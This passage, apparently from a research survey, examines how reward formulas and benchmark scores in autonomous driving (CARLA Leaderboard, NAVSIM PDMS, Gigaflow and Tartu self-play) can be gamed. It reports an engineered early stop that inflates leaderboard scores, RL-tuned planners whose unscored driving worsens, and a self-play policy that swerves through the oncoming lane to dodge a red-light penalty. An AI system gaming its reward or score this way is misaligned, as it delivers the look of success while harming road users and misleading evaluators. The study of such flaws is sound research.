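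*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes automating part of the audit. Designers write the reward as a set of states, with rules about which rewards may rise or fall in each. A program then searches a model of the vehicle for any sequence of events that breaks a rule, such as one in which a reward increases after the situation has become unsafe, so that designers can correct the formula before training starts. The search covers only the rules the designers wrote down, so it is better at catching mistakes in a formula than omissions.

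*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists the reward terms used in CARLA research, including a small bonus for every time step without a collision. A parked car would also receive that bonus, and some policies trained with shaped rewards have learned to stand still. Whether parking scores best depends on the other terms, so an audit has to evaluate the whole formula.

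### Why stopping early can raise a driving score

Benchmark scores need the same scrutiny as rewards, because they determine which systems win. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition, ranks systems by a driving score. In version 2.0, this score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6, hitting a fixed object by 0.65 and running a red light by 0.7.

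Suppose that a car commits λ infractions per kilometre, each with a factor of q. After x kilometres of a route of length L, its score is

S(x) = 100 × (x/L) × q^(λx).

The score is highest where its derivative is zero, which is at

x* = 1 / (λ × ln(1/q)).

If a car commits one infraction per kilometre and each infraction multiplies its score by 0.7, the score peaks at x* = 2.8 km. On a 12 km route, a car that stops there has completed 23% of the distance with a penalty factor of 0.37, and scores about 8.6 out of 100. A car that finishes has a penalty factor of 0.7¹², or 0.014, and scores about 1.4.

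Each kilometre adds the same distance but also brings a 30% penalty on the score. The second kilometre doubles the distance, which more than offsets the penalty. The fourth increases the distance by only a third, which is too little to offset it because 1.33 × 0.7 is less than 1.

The penalty factor at the best stopping point is always 1/e, or about 0.37. A car that can finish with a higher factor gains nothing by stopping early, so this flaw affects bad drivers on long routes. On the 150-metre routes of Bench2Drive, a car would have to commit an infraction about every 50 metres for stopping early to raise its score.

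In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024), Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues calculated when stopping before the end of a route would raise the score of their competition entry, a version of the driving model TransFuser++. For a 10.3 km route, they found that stopping early raises the score if infractions multiply it by less than 0.907 per kilometre. They estimated 0.43 for their car, which put the best stopping point at 1.18 km. Because the estimates were rough, they set the car's target speed to zero after 1.5 km.

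On 20 long validation routes, which average 12.4 km, the stop raised the car's score from 0.96 to 5.10, although the car drove no better and completed 11% of the distance instead of 69%. With the test town kept out of the training data, the stop raised the score from 1.08 to 3.73.

### Who was doing the optimising

TransFuser++ learned by imitating a rule-based planner and never trained on the driving score. Zimmerlin and colleagues found the flaw in the score with calculus and added the early stop by hand, so the exploit was theirs rather than the policy's. They disclosed this, argue that competitors had to stop early under this metric to remain competitive, and proposed a replacement. Their entry came second on the competition's sensor track in 2024 and first on its map track.

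It is less certain how many of their rivals did the same. The top entry in their comparison, CarLLaVA, scored 6.9 while completing only 18.1% of the distance, and the others completed less. Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that all the good entries stopped early, "either explicitly or implicitly". CarLLaVA's penalty factor of 0.42 is consistent with this, since it is close to the 0.37 that an ideal stop would produce. But a car that gets stuck or runs out of time also completes little of its route, so these figures cannot prove that CarLLaVA's engineers programmed a stop.

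Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, also leave the question open. They say that the earlier Leaderboard results of both CarLLaVA and TransFuser++ relied on a formula that encouraged early stopping, but that claim is only about the formula.

The previous version of the Leaderboard had influenced engineers less deliberately. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) reports that version 1.0 did not penalise slow driving and let cars ignore stop signs. Pedestrians hardly mattered because the cars drove so slowly. The original PlanT planner matched its expert teacher on this benchmark while driving unnaturally slowly and ignoring stop signs and pedestrians. It could not have learned to avoid pedestrians because its designers had not included them in its inputs.

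### How the revised formulas work

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed basing the penalty on infractions per kilometre instead of their total number. A car with a steady infraction rate keeps the same penalty factor however far it drives, so its score rises in proportion to distance. Gerstenecker and colleagues later used this normalised score on the long validation routes, where TransFuser++ scored 4.94 without an early stop.

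The organisers chose a different repair for Leaderboard 2.1. As Koran and colleagues describe it, the penalty factor is now

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is a coefficient for how serious they are, such as 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for hitting a vehicle. With λ infractions of one type per kilometre, the score after x kilometres is

S(x) = 100 × (x/L) / (1 + cλx),

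and its derivative is (100/L) / (1 + cλx)². This is positive at every distance, so driving further always raises the score. The table applies both formulas to a car that hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 12 km route.

| Distance driven | Score, Leaderboard 2.0 | Score, Leaderboard 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 2 km | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| 6 km | 2.3 | 9.6 |
| 12 km | 0.2 | 10.6 |

The new formula can still reward stopping early when infractions are not spread evenly along the route. If a car has driven 11 km of a 12 km route without a fault and is certain to hit a vehicle in the last kilometre, it scores 91.7 by stopping and 58.8 (100/1.7) by carrying on. The normalised score would favour finishing, because one collision in 12 km reduces it by only about 4%. To exploit version 2.1, an engineer would need to know where the dangerous part of the route was, which is much harder than stopping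 the car after a set distance.

The last 6 km in the table add only one point but involve six more collisions. On a real road, a car that drives this badly should stop. The revised score better measures how well a system can complete a route, but a system gets no credit for recognising that it should not be driving.

### From an incentive to a driving policy

These calculations show which drives score highest. For early stopping, there is also clear evidence of an effect on behaviour, because the engineers reported adding the stop and measuring what it did. The reward audit has no comparable evidence for the formulas that favour crash-prone driving. Most of the eight closely studied papers with shaped rewards judged their trained cars by other measures, such as collision rates, and only three reported how much reward the cars had earned.

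A high collision rate alone does not show whether a scoring formula is at fault. A car trained on CARLA's 2017 formula might crash because a crash scores 501 and staying parked scores 0, which would be a fault in the formula. It might also crash because it has not yet learned to finish the route and earn 1,003, which would be a failure to learn. To tell these apart, researchers have to optimise a driving policy on a known score and compare how it drives before and after.

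## Experiments comparing driving before and after optimising a score

In a September 2026 preprint, Zhu and colleagues at the University of North Texas and Toyota InfoTech Labs compared planners before and after optimising a score, using seven pairs on NAVSIM and an eighth on another benchmark. They measured things the score leaves out, and edited individual plans to find out which changes in driving affect the score.

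### How NAVSIM scores a plan

NAVSIM evaluates a single four-second path among recorded traffic. Zhu and colleagues represent the path as eight positions half a second apart. A tracking controller, here a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), computes steering and acceleration that keep the car near the path without abrupt commands. A bicycle model, which simplifies the car to one front wheel and one rear wheel, turns those commands into motion. NAVSIM scores this simulated motion, not the path the planner proposed.

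The main score is the Predictive Driver Model Score:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| NC (no at-fault collisions) | 0 if the car causes a collision, 0.5 if it hits only a static object, otherwise 1 |
| DAC (drivable-area compliance) | 0 if any part of the car leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1 |
| EP (ego progress) | Distance covered along the route, compared with a rule-based reference planner |
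| TTC (time to collision) | Whether the car stays far enough, in time, from a possible collision |
| C (comfort) | 1 if acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within fixed limits, otherwise 0 |

NC and DAC multiply everything else, so a plan that leaves the road scores zero however well it does on the other terms. Suppose a plan scores 1 on both, passes the TTC and comfort checks, and covers 30 metres where the reference planner would have safely covered 40. Its progress term is 0.75 and its PDMS is (3.75 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.90. A plan that covered 40 metres or more would score 1, because progress beyond the reference earns nothing extra.

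### The planners and their training

Zhu and colleagues downloaded planners that other groups had trained and released, in versions from before and after optimisation. In four pairs, the first version was trained by imitation learning and the second was then trained further by reinforcement learning: two sizes of ReCogDrive (2 billion and 8 billion parameters), Qwen-Drive and NoRD. All four build on vision-language models, which take images and text as input. DiffusionDrive, which produces a path by gradually removing noise from a random one, moved from imitation to reinforcement learning between its first and second releases. GTRS-Dense selects from a large set of candidate paths, and its second version learned from the scores of those paths instead of from an expert. TOAD keeps a trained model fixed and searches for a higher-scoring path while the car drives.

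ReCogDrive shows how directly a score can become a reward. As Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) describe in *ReCogDrive*, the planner proposes a group of paths for each scene, and NAVSIM simulates every path and returns its PDMS as the reward r. The algorithm then calculates

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

and makes the paths with a positive A more likely. Two paths with the same PDMS get the same A, so the reward gives training no reason to prefer the smoother one. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, reports that most reinforcement learning methods for refining driving planners use this kind of group comparison.

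Reinforcement learning improved aspects of ReCogDrive's driving that people want improved, according to its developers' figures. Its PDMS rose from 86.8 to 89.6 out of 100. The share of plans that left the drivable area fell from 4.9% to 2.2%, and the progress term rose from 81.1 to 83.5. The collision term hardly changed. Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes the planner's paths safer and "more human-like", but PDMS has no term for resemblance to human driving.

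### Changes in driving that leave the score unchanged

A change in driving can leave PDMS unchanged because the formula omits it, because the driving still passes a threshold, or because the tracking controller removes the change before scoring.

The wrong-way plans described earlier tested the effect of leaving driving direction out of the score. Zhu and colleagues started from a path along the centre of the route, shifted it sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres, and kept only shifted paths that still avoided collisions, stayed on the drivable area and made almost the same progress. This left the 42 pairs, from 37 scenes, whose average scores were almost identical. If driving direction had multiplied the score as collisions do, the shifted paths would have scored about 0.80 lower. Because a shifted path that hit an oncoming car would have failed the collision check and been excluded, the test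 shows only that PDMS does not penalise driving on the wrong side of an empty stretch of road.

Plans rarely fail the comfort term. In 291,504 evaluations on navtest, NAVSIM's main test set of 12,146 scenes, comfort failed 410 times, or 0.14%. One of the term's six checks can never fail, because the simulator's vehicle model always gives a sideways acceleration of zero. The other five have wide limits. On navhard, a harder set of 450 scenes, both DiffusionDrive versions and the recorded human drivers reached, on average, only about a third of the nearest limit. Almost every plan that stays on the road without a collision therefore receives the same two-twelfths for comfort.

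Such wide limits also leave many plans tied. The second version of DiffusionDrive generates 800 candidate paths per scene, and in 274 of the 450 navhard scenes more than one candidate shared the highest PDMS. The tied groups averaged 147 paths, and the score did not distinguish the smooth ones from those that zigzagged.

To measure zigzags, Zhu and colleagues calculate heading jitter. If θᵢ is the direction of the i-th segment of a plan, in radians, then

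jitter = Σ |θᵢ₊₁ − 2θᵢ + θᵢ₋₁|.

A straight line has zero jitter, and so does a steady bend, because its heading changes by the same amount at every step. A path with headings of 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.1 has a jitter of 0.4. Among the tied candidates, jitter averaged 0.43 for the smoothest path in each scene and 7.29 for the most jagged.

Tracking removes much of the sharp turning in a plan before scoring, because a simulated car cannot turn sharply left and right every half second and the controller steers a smoother course through the middle. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the peak in the simulated car's motion rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². In Qwen-Drive's optimised plans, acceleration peaked at 1.65 m/s² and deceleration at 1.88 m/s², while the simulated car reached 0.28 and 0.53 m/s², close to the figures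 for recorded human drivers.

Zhu and colleagues then smoothed DiffusionDrive's optimised plans by replacing each interior position with the average of that position and its two neighbours. This removed 70% of the heading jitter on navhard and 74% on another test set, but PDMS changed by −0.003 and +0.007, neither distinguishable from zero. They also evened out the speeds in Qwen-Drive's plans, which nearly halved the largest planned change of speed but lowered the score by only 0.0002.

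Whether this is a fault in the benchmark is debatable. Real cars also have controllers between the planner and the wheels, and Zhu and colleagues accept that it is not a failure when a planner and controller work well together. A jagged plan becomes a problem if another controller follows it more closely, and PDMS does not detect this risk.

### The same planners before and after optimisation

The edited plans show what a planner could change without losing points. To show what planners do change when they are optimised, the table compares the released versions on navtest. Direction compliance depends on the greatest distance the car travels against traffic in any one second, and is 1 for less than 2 metres, 0.5 for 2 to 6 metres, and 0 beyond that. Lane keeping is the share of scenes in which the car never spends two seconds more than half a metre from the route's centre line, ignoring junctions.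 PDMS gives no weight to direction compliance, lane keeping or jitter. An asterisk marks a change that did not pass all of the study's statistical checks.

| Planner | PDMS | Direction compliance | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
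| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985* | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.893 → 0.903 | 0.985 → 0.981 | 0.875 → 0.866 | 0.48 → 0.50* |
| TOAD | 0.948 → 0.949* | 0.969 → 0.965 | 0.849 → 0.840 | 0.39 → 0.25 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

The falls in direction compliance are small. ReCogDrive-2B's fall of 0.013 is equal to about 160 of the 12,146 scenes going from full marks to none, or twice as many losing half a mark. The measure includes positions inside junctions, where a turning car may briefly overlap an oncoming lane, but the fall is still 0.011 when Zhu and colleagues exclude junctions. Lane keeping fell by more, from 86% of scenes to 80%, although drivers sometimes leave the centre of a lane for good reason, such as to give a cyclist more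 room.

Jitter rose much more, more than tripling for ReCogDrive-2B. This also counts against the developers' description of the paths as more human-like. The smoothing edit moved at least one position in each plan, and the largest movement per plan averaged 0.099 metres for recorded human drivers. For ReCogDrive-2B, it averaged 0.105 metres after imitation learning and 0.288 metres after reinforcement learning, so by this measure the planner's driving was close to human at first and became less so.

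However, the jitter is probably not an exploit. Knox and colleagues check whether a drive with the bad behaviour scores higher than the same drive without it. DiffusionDrive's smoothed plans scored as well as its jagged ones, so zigzagging does not seem to have raised the planner's score. The jitter more likely arises because reinforcement learning tries many random variations of a path and PDMS does nothing to remove the harmless-looking ones. Nobody has run the same check on the optimised planners' wrong-way driving. It may raise their scores, for example by cutting a corner to make more progress, or it may be drift that the score does not correct.

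NoRD shows that optimising an incomplete score doesn't necessarily make the unscored parts of driving worse. Its PDMS rose by 0.108, the largest gain in the table, while its direction compliance and lane keeping improved and its jitter fell. The gap between its planned and simulated positions stayed about the same. NoRD and ReCogDrive both trained on PDMS, with the same omissions and thresholds.

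NoRD differs from the other planners in at least two ways that might explain this. First, it had much more room to improve. Even after reinforcement learning it scored 0.846, which is lower than ReCogDrive-2B's score before reinforcement learning. NoRD's direction compliance rose while ReCogDrive-2B's fell, but NoRD's still ended slightly lower. Second, NoRD builds its plans from a fixed set of human-derived movements, which may prevent it from learning a jagged path. Zhu and colleagues did not test either explanation. Doing so would require retraining NoRD from a stronger start or without the fixed set.

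Much of NoRD's gain came from crashing or leaving the road less often. A plan that does either gets no credit for progress, and the share of NoRD's plans that avoided both rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. Among those plans, the progress score barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.847. The reported average progress score therefore rose by 0.091, even though NoRD's plans became slower and 0.66 metres shorter.

### Searching for a higher score without retraining

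The planners in the table changed in many ways during training, so it is hard to attribute any one change to the score. TOAD, introduced in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026), allows a cleaner comparison because the model stays the same. It uses a neural network trained to predict the terms of the benchmark score. TOAD generates 64 variations of the acceleration and turning in the planner's own path, keeps the eight that the network scores highest, generates 64 more around those, and repeats.

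Zhu and colleagues followed the highest-scoring candidate through this search on navhard. After one round, its actual PDMS rose by 0.008, while its direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91. When choosing which path to drive, TOAD also penalises discomfort and distance from the original path. After ten rounds, the path it would drive had a direction compliance of 0.931, against 0.906 for the highest-scoring candidate. In a later version whose search objective includes driving direction, compliance rose slightly. That version also used a different trained model and different weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding direction.

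A learned scorer can also mispredict the benchmark score, and a stronger search makes this worse. Xu and colleagues paired a planner called iPad with GTRS-A, a scorer trained only on a fixed set of paths. On NAVSIM's extended score, iPad alone achieved 34.7 out of 100. When GTRS-A only chose among iPad's existing paths, the result was 34.5. When the search could create new paths to raise GTRS-A's rating, the result fell to 23.9, because the search found paths that GTRS-A rated highly but that scored poorly on the benchmark. With a scorer that had learned to judge freely generated paths, the same search raised iPad's score to 49.8. Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026), whose *CLOVER* planner scores 94.5 on PDMS, also warn that directly maximising a learned score can exploit the scorer's errors.

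The best planners now score about as high on PDMS as the recorded human drivers, who get 94.8 in Xu and colleagues' comparison, so there is little room for the kind of improvement NoRD made. On navtest, TOAD raised an already strong planner's PDMS by 0.001, which is not distinguishable from zero. It also lowered the planner's direction compliance by 0.004, a change that is distinguishable from zero.

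### A second benchmark: jerk in Plan-R1

In NAVSIM the controller hides much of the change in a plan, so a change in the car's actual motion is stronger evidence. Zhu and colleagues looked for such a change in Plan-R1, a planner for the closed-loop benchmark nuPlan. Plan-R1 drove 15-second scenarios and replanned ten times a second. Its reward used most of the terms in nuPlan's closed-loop score but weighted them differently. Comfort was pass or fail, so jerk below the limit carried no penalty.

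Reinforcement learning raised the closed-loop score from 0.855 to 0.889 when the other vehicles followed their recordings, and from 0.810 to 0.877 when they reacted. The car left the road less often, made more progress and kept to the speed limit more reliably. But its average peak jerk along the direction of travel rose by 18% with recorded traffic, from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³, and by 24% with reactive traffic, from 0.85 to 1.05 m/s³. The comfort term showed no reliable change with recorded traffic.

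A passenger might not notice the difference, since NAVSIM's limit for the same quantity is 4.13 m/s³. Still, as the threshold argument predicts, the ride became rougher within the range that earns full marks for comfort. Most people would probably accept a rougher ride from a car that leaves the road less often. Plan-R1's planned paths also became less jagged, so the large rise in jitter on NAVSIM is not a general effect of reinforcement learning.

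### Gains that reverse when the planner has to replan

All the NAVSIM results so far come from single plans. To test whether the gains last when a planner must keep driving, Zhu and colleagues used the simulator from *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which renders new camera images as the car moves. They ran 288 four-second scenes in which the planner made a new plan every half second and the traffic was replayed from recordings. The scenes come from a different planner's failures, so they are harder than ordinary driving.

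They compared two ways of carrying out the plans. One was NAVSIM's controller and vehicle model. The other was playback, which the released simulator uses. It moves the car exactly to where the plan placed it half a second later, at the speed the plan implies, even if no real car could move that way. For each planner, both methods used the same scenes and scoring, and the first plan in every scene was identical. The table gives the average PDMS before and after optimisation, with changes calculated from unrounded scores.

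| Planner | With the controller | Change | With playback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 → 0.854 | +0.093 |

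Both versions of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive improved with the controller but became much worse with playback. After reinforcement learning, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller but rose from 26 to 111 with playback. NoRD and TOAD improved under both methods.

Recorded traffic does not seem to explain the reversals. In an earlier set of playback runs, Zhu and colleagues also let the other vehicles react. The two ReCogDrive planners and Qwen-Drive lost 0.18 to 0.36 points after optimisation, although they had gained 0.05 to 0.09 when NAVSIM scored single plans from these scenes. An open-loop gain can therefore become a closed-loop loss, at least with playback.

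This failure was reflected in PDMS, which fell when the cars crashed and left the road. It arose because ReCogDrive's reward scored one four-second plan at a time, after the controller had smoothed it. During training, the planner never faced the situations that its own plans would create, so nothing penalised a plan that led to a worse one half a second later.

Playback is also artificial. No real car can match every position and speed its planner outputs, so a loss of 0.388 does not predict how Qwen-Drive would perform on a road. Using a controller is more realistic, and with it optimisation raised the score of every planner in the comparison. But those gains depended on the controller, which the benchmark score does not identify, so a developer who changed it could not assume that the gains would remain.

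### How a planner can keep slowing down and still speed up

Qwen-Drive's playback runs show how a series of reasonable-looking plans can produce a crash. Most of the optimised plans had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead, but the simulator carried out only the first half second of each plan, and the next plan then set a higher speed.

Suppose that a plan has the car travelling at 6.0 m/s after half a second and 5.5 m/s after a full second. The simulator moves the car forward half a second, to 6.0 m/s, and the planner makes a new plan. The old plan had the car at 5.5 m/s half a second from now, but the new plan has it at 7.7 m/s. The change in the car's speed over that half second is

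planned change + revision = −0.5 + 2.2 = +1.7 m/s.

If this happens every time, the car accelerates continuously although each plan includes slowing down.

Zhu and colleagues measured the speed revision in 287 scenes. After reinforcement learning, 82.6% of Qwen-Drive's plans had the car slowing down over that interval, yet the average revision was +2.18 m/s, and all seven revisions were upward in 196 scenes. Before reinforcement learning, the average was −0.26 m/s, and all seven were upward in only one scene. In one junction scene, the optimised planner accelerated from 18 to 62 km/h in four seconds and left the road. The earlier imitation version stopped, then drove on towards the junction and stayed on the road.

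Some of ReCogDrive's plans had a different fault, moving the car forward for half a second and then backward. With playback, the share of such plans rose from 18% before optimisation to 36% after it for the 2B version, and from 8% to 35% for the 8B version.

With the controller in place, Qwen-Drive's average revision after reinforcement learning was only +0.58 m/s. The controller may prevent the runaway by keeping the car from reaching the high speed at the start of each plan, so the next plan begins from a lower speed. The planner's ability to respond to the new state matters. When Zhu and colleagues froze Qwen-Drive's first plan and followed it to the end, switching from the controller to playback changed the optimised version's score by only −0.005.

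The experiments have not shown which part of the motion the controller needs to remove. It could be the abrupt speeds, the sideways zigzags or something else, and finding out would require filtering each one separately. Reinforcement learning also did not always make planners rely more on the controller to correct their plans. The largest gap between Qwen-Drive's planned and simulated positions shrank after training, from 0.61 to 0.56 metres on average.

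### Evidence from other groups

Planners with high PDMS tend to drive well in closed loop. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues at Bosch, 2026) collected published results for eight planners scored on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, where the other cars react. The rank correlation between PDMS and Bench2Drive's driving score was 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. An older open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, did not correlate significantly with closed-loop performance in a comparison of seven planners, three of which were also among the eight.

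This is good evidence that PDMS can be used to tell weak planners from strong ones. It doesn't contradict the reversals, because it comes from comparing different planners, while Zhu and colleagues compared the same planner before and after optimisation. Wang and colleagues say the relationship within a single design could differ in either direction. The comparison also covers only eight planners, and a planner's Bench2Drive score can vary by about five points between runs.

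The main exception in their ranking was a planner called SafeDrive. It scored best of the eight on all three safety terms (avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision) and third on PDMS, but came only fifth in closed loop, where the other cars could react. Wang and colleagues blame overcautious driving, which Bench2Drive can penalise. This is doubtful, because the version of the scoring rules that they used reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it, and in their data two planners that made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM still beat it in closed loop.

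Independent evidence supports a real improvement from TOAD. Xu and colleagues tested it in HUGSIM, another closed-loop simulator, without adjusting TOAD for it. The driving score rose on scenes from three of four datasets, with the largest gain on nuScenes, from 39.7 to 49.9. It fell slightly on the fourth, from 44.2 to 42.8, where the car completed less of its route. Together with TOAD's gains under both of Zhu and colleagues' methods, these results suggest that optimising a score can improve closed-loop driving when the search stays close to the original plan, although neither group tested whether that restriction was the reason.

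*World Engine* trains planners on synthesised versions of rare dangerous events and reports 45.5% fewer collisions in an industrial closed-loop simulator. It also reports about 200 km of road testing in which the safety driver never had to take over. That distance is too short to establish much. If interventions occur at a constant rate, a car that needed one every 67 km on average would still have a 5% chance of completing the test without any. Zhu and colleagues cite results from the same project as evidence that open-loop gains do not always carry over to closed loop.

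None of these comparisons can show how often optimising a score harms driving. Zhu and colleagues tested one released model of each kind, and another training run of the same planner might have given a different result. They could not retrain a planner with a single reward term removed, which would be the most direct way to show that omitting the term caused a decline. The planners trained by reinforcement learning had first learned from human driving, and this may have kept them on the correct side of the road even where the score did not depend on it.

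## Experiments training drivers from scratch on simple rewards

Unlike the planners refined on NAVSIM, a policy trained from scratch has no habits learned from human drivers. Its driving comes only from its reward, the simulator and the other simulated cars, so bad driving is easier to trace to a gap in the reward.

### How self-play trains a driver

In self-play, a single neural network drives every car in the simulator. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, by a team at Apple, describes an unusually large example called Gigaflow. Each drive starts with up to 150 cars at random places on a map, each with a destination and up to three waypoints. Every 0.3 seconds, each car receives a list of numbers describing its own motion, the surrounding road, nearby traffic lights, the way to its next waypoint, and the position, size and speed of the 20 nearest vehicles. It does not receive the other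 cars' destinations. The network chooses one of 12 combinations of forward and sideways changes in acceleration for each car, the simulator moves all the cars, and each car receives its own reward.

At first the choices are random, and the cars crash or leave the road. A second network learns to predict how much reward a car will collect from a given situation. When an action turns out better than predicted, the algorithm makes it more likely in similar situations, and when it turns out worse, less likely. This method is a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which all the policies in this section use. Because the cars share one network, they learn from each other's experience, and the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy improves.

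This process uses no recordings of human driving, but people still influence it through the maps, the simulator's rules and the reward. Gigaflow's reward, for example, includes a small penalty for facing against a lane's direction, so the cars do not have to learn unaided which side of the road to use.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. Some skills appear late. In one test, a blockage forces several motorway lanes into one. After 5 billion simulated steps, cars in the leftmost lane usually failed to merge, but after 100 billion every car got through reliably. The Apple team also saw cars take turns merging in dense traffic, a convention that human drivers value, although the reward has no term for it.

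### Randomised reward weights

Gigaflow gives a car 1 point for reaching each waypoint and 1 point for reaching its destination. It deducts points for collisions, leaving the road and crossing the line at a red light, and has smaller terms for comfort, lane position, lane direction, reversing and forward motion. Each car draws most of its weights at random at the start of a drive and receives them as part of its input. The collision weight can be anything from 0 to 3 and the red-light weight anything from 0 to 1, so some cars stop at every red light and others have almost no reason to.

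Reward conditioning trains one policy to drive cars with different reward weights. A car cannot see the other cars' weights, so it has to learn to cope with reckless drivers as well as careful ones. After training, developers can choose the weights they want without retraining the policy. However, the weights only adjust terms already in the reward, and Gigaflow's reward has no penalty for delaying a queue of other drivers.

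The developers also removed an incentive to run red lights by limiting them to ten seconds in the training simulator, instead of changing the reward. Training discounts future reward by 0.1% per step, so waiting slightly reduces the value of later rewards. A car with four points still to collect loses at most 0.13 points by waiting ten seconds, far less than the full red-light penalty of 1. If the light stayed red for 90 seconds, the loss could reach 1.04 points, and running the light could score higher. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* reports that the policy still waited at much longer red lights in benchmarks.

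Gigaflow scored 93.8 on the nuPlan benchmark, against 92.2 for the best earlier planner, and between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes. The policy never trained on these scores, so it cannot have learned to exploit them, although it did train on altered versions of CARLA's maps. In Waymax, a simulator based on recorded Waymo scenes, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The developers reviewed the collisions and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

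In a long self-play test, the cars averaged over 3 million km between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. This comparison should be read with caution. The simulated count is stricter in one way, since it includes any contact or departure from the road. But all the other drivers were copies of the same policy with its weights set for safety, and the developers had removed the random disturbances used in training and made each vehicle appear slightly larger to the others.

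Gigaflow's driving was only partly human-like. On a Waymo test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for the recorded drivers and 0.50 for cars that never moved.

### The Tartu policies and the red-light trick

Sisask and colleagues set out to build a similar system that could eventually drive in Tartu. Their map has 436 km of lanes, and each training scene places 32 cars in a 200-metre square. The main policy has about 640,000 adjustable parameters, roughly a tenth as many as Gigaflow's, and trained on 57 years of driving. The two systems have similar rewards, which the table compares. The ranges in the table come from the random weights, and the speed-dependent figures assume a car moving at 10 m/s.

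| Event | Gigaflow | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +1 | +0.25 |
| Collision | −1 to −4 | 0 to −2 |
| Leaving the road | 0 to −3 | 0 to −2 |
| Crossing the line at a red light | 0 to −1 | 0 to −1 |
| One second against the lane direction | about 0 to −0.28 | about 0 to −0.25 |
| Crossing a stop or yield line | Unclear | 0 |

On CARLA's public test routes, the Tartu policy scored 29 out of 100 and Gigaflow scored 93. Red-light violations were among the main reasons for the Tartu policy's lower score. About 16% of the red-light violations that the researchers inspected came from the trick described earlier, in which the car goes around the end of the red line through the oncoming lane. This is the only behavior of their policies that Sisask and colleagues call reward hacking.

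Whether the trick raises the score depends on the weights. The researchers set all the penalties to their maximum for testing, so a car loses 1 point for crossing the red line. It loses 0.25 points per second for facing against the lane direction, assuming that the simulator measures direction from the oncoming lane while the car is in it. A waiting car misses out on about 0.05 points per second, because waypoints are worth 0.25 points and lie about five seconds apart. A one-second swing into the oncoming lane therefore loses far fewer points than crossing the line. It also loses fewer points than waiting if the light will stay red for more than another five seconds.

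In training, the penalty for the trick was often even smaller. About half the cars were randomly assigned a much lower weight for lane direction, and these lost at most 0.025 points for each second in the oncoming lane, the same as for half a second of waiting. Because all the cars share one network, a habit that increased reward under the low weights may have carried over to cars with higher weights, but the study did not test this.

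Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe that it modelled and penalised them in almost the same way. Nothing in the table obviously explains the difference, since the detour reduces the reward by about as much in both systems. It might be because Gigaflow had a larger network, over 150 times as much driving experience, or training maps based on those in the CARLA test.

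An earlier version of the Tartu cars instead exploited a simulator that put no limit on tyre grip. The cars took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, because slowing down would have lost them time with no benefit. After the researchers added a limit on friction, cars that entered a bend too fast drifted wide.

### Which traffic rules emerged without a reward

Sisask and colleagues deliberately left stop and yield lines out of the reward, so the policy had nothing to exploit at stop signs. A two-second stop on an empty road would lose the policy about 0.1 points and earn nothing. Rewarding cars for yielding would be difficult, because the group has not found a general way for a program to decide whether a car has yielded. The policy still usually stopped when another car was approaching, which it could learn from the collision penalty alone.

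To see which other rules the policy had picked up, the researchers built test scenes on the Tartu map and watched the results.

| Situation | Scenes | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|
| Car starts in the wrong lane for its turn | 128 | Changed lanes before turning in all but one |
| Side road with a yield line meets a main road | 63 | Side-road car gave way in 41% |
| Pedestrian waits at a crossing | 64 | Stopped in 39% |
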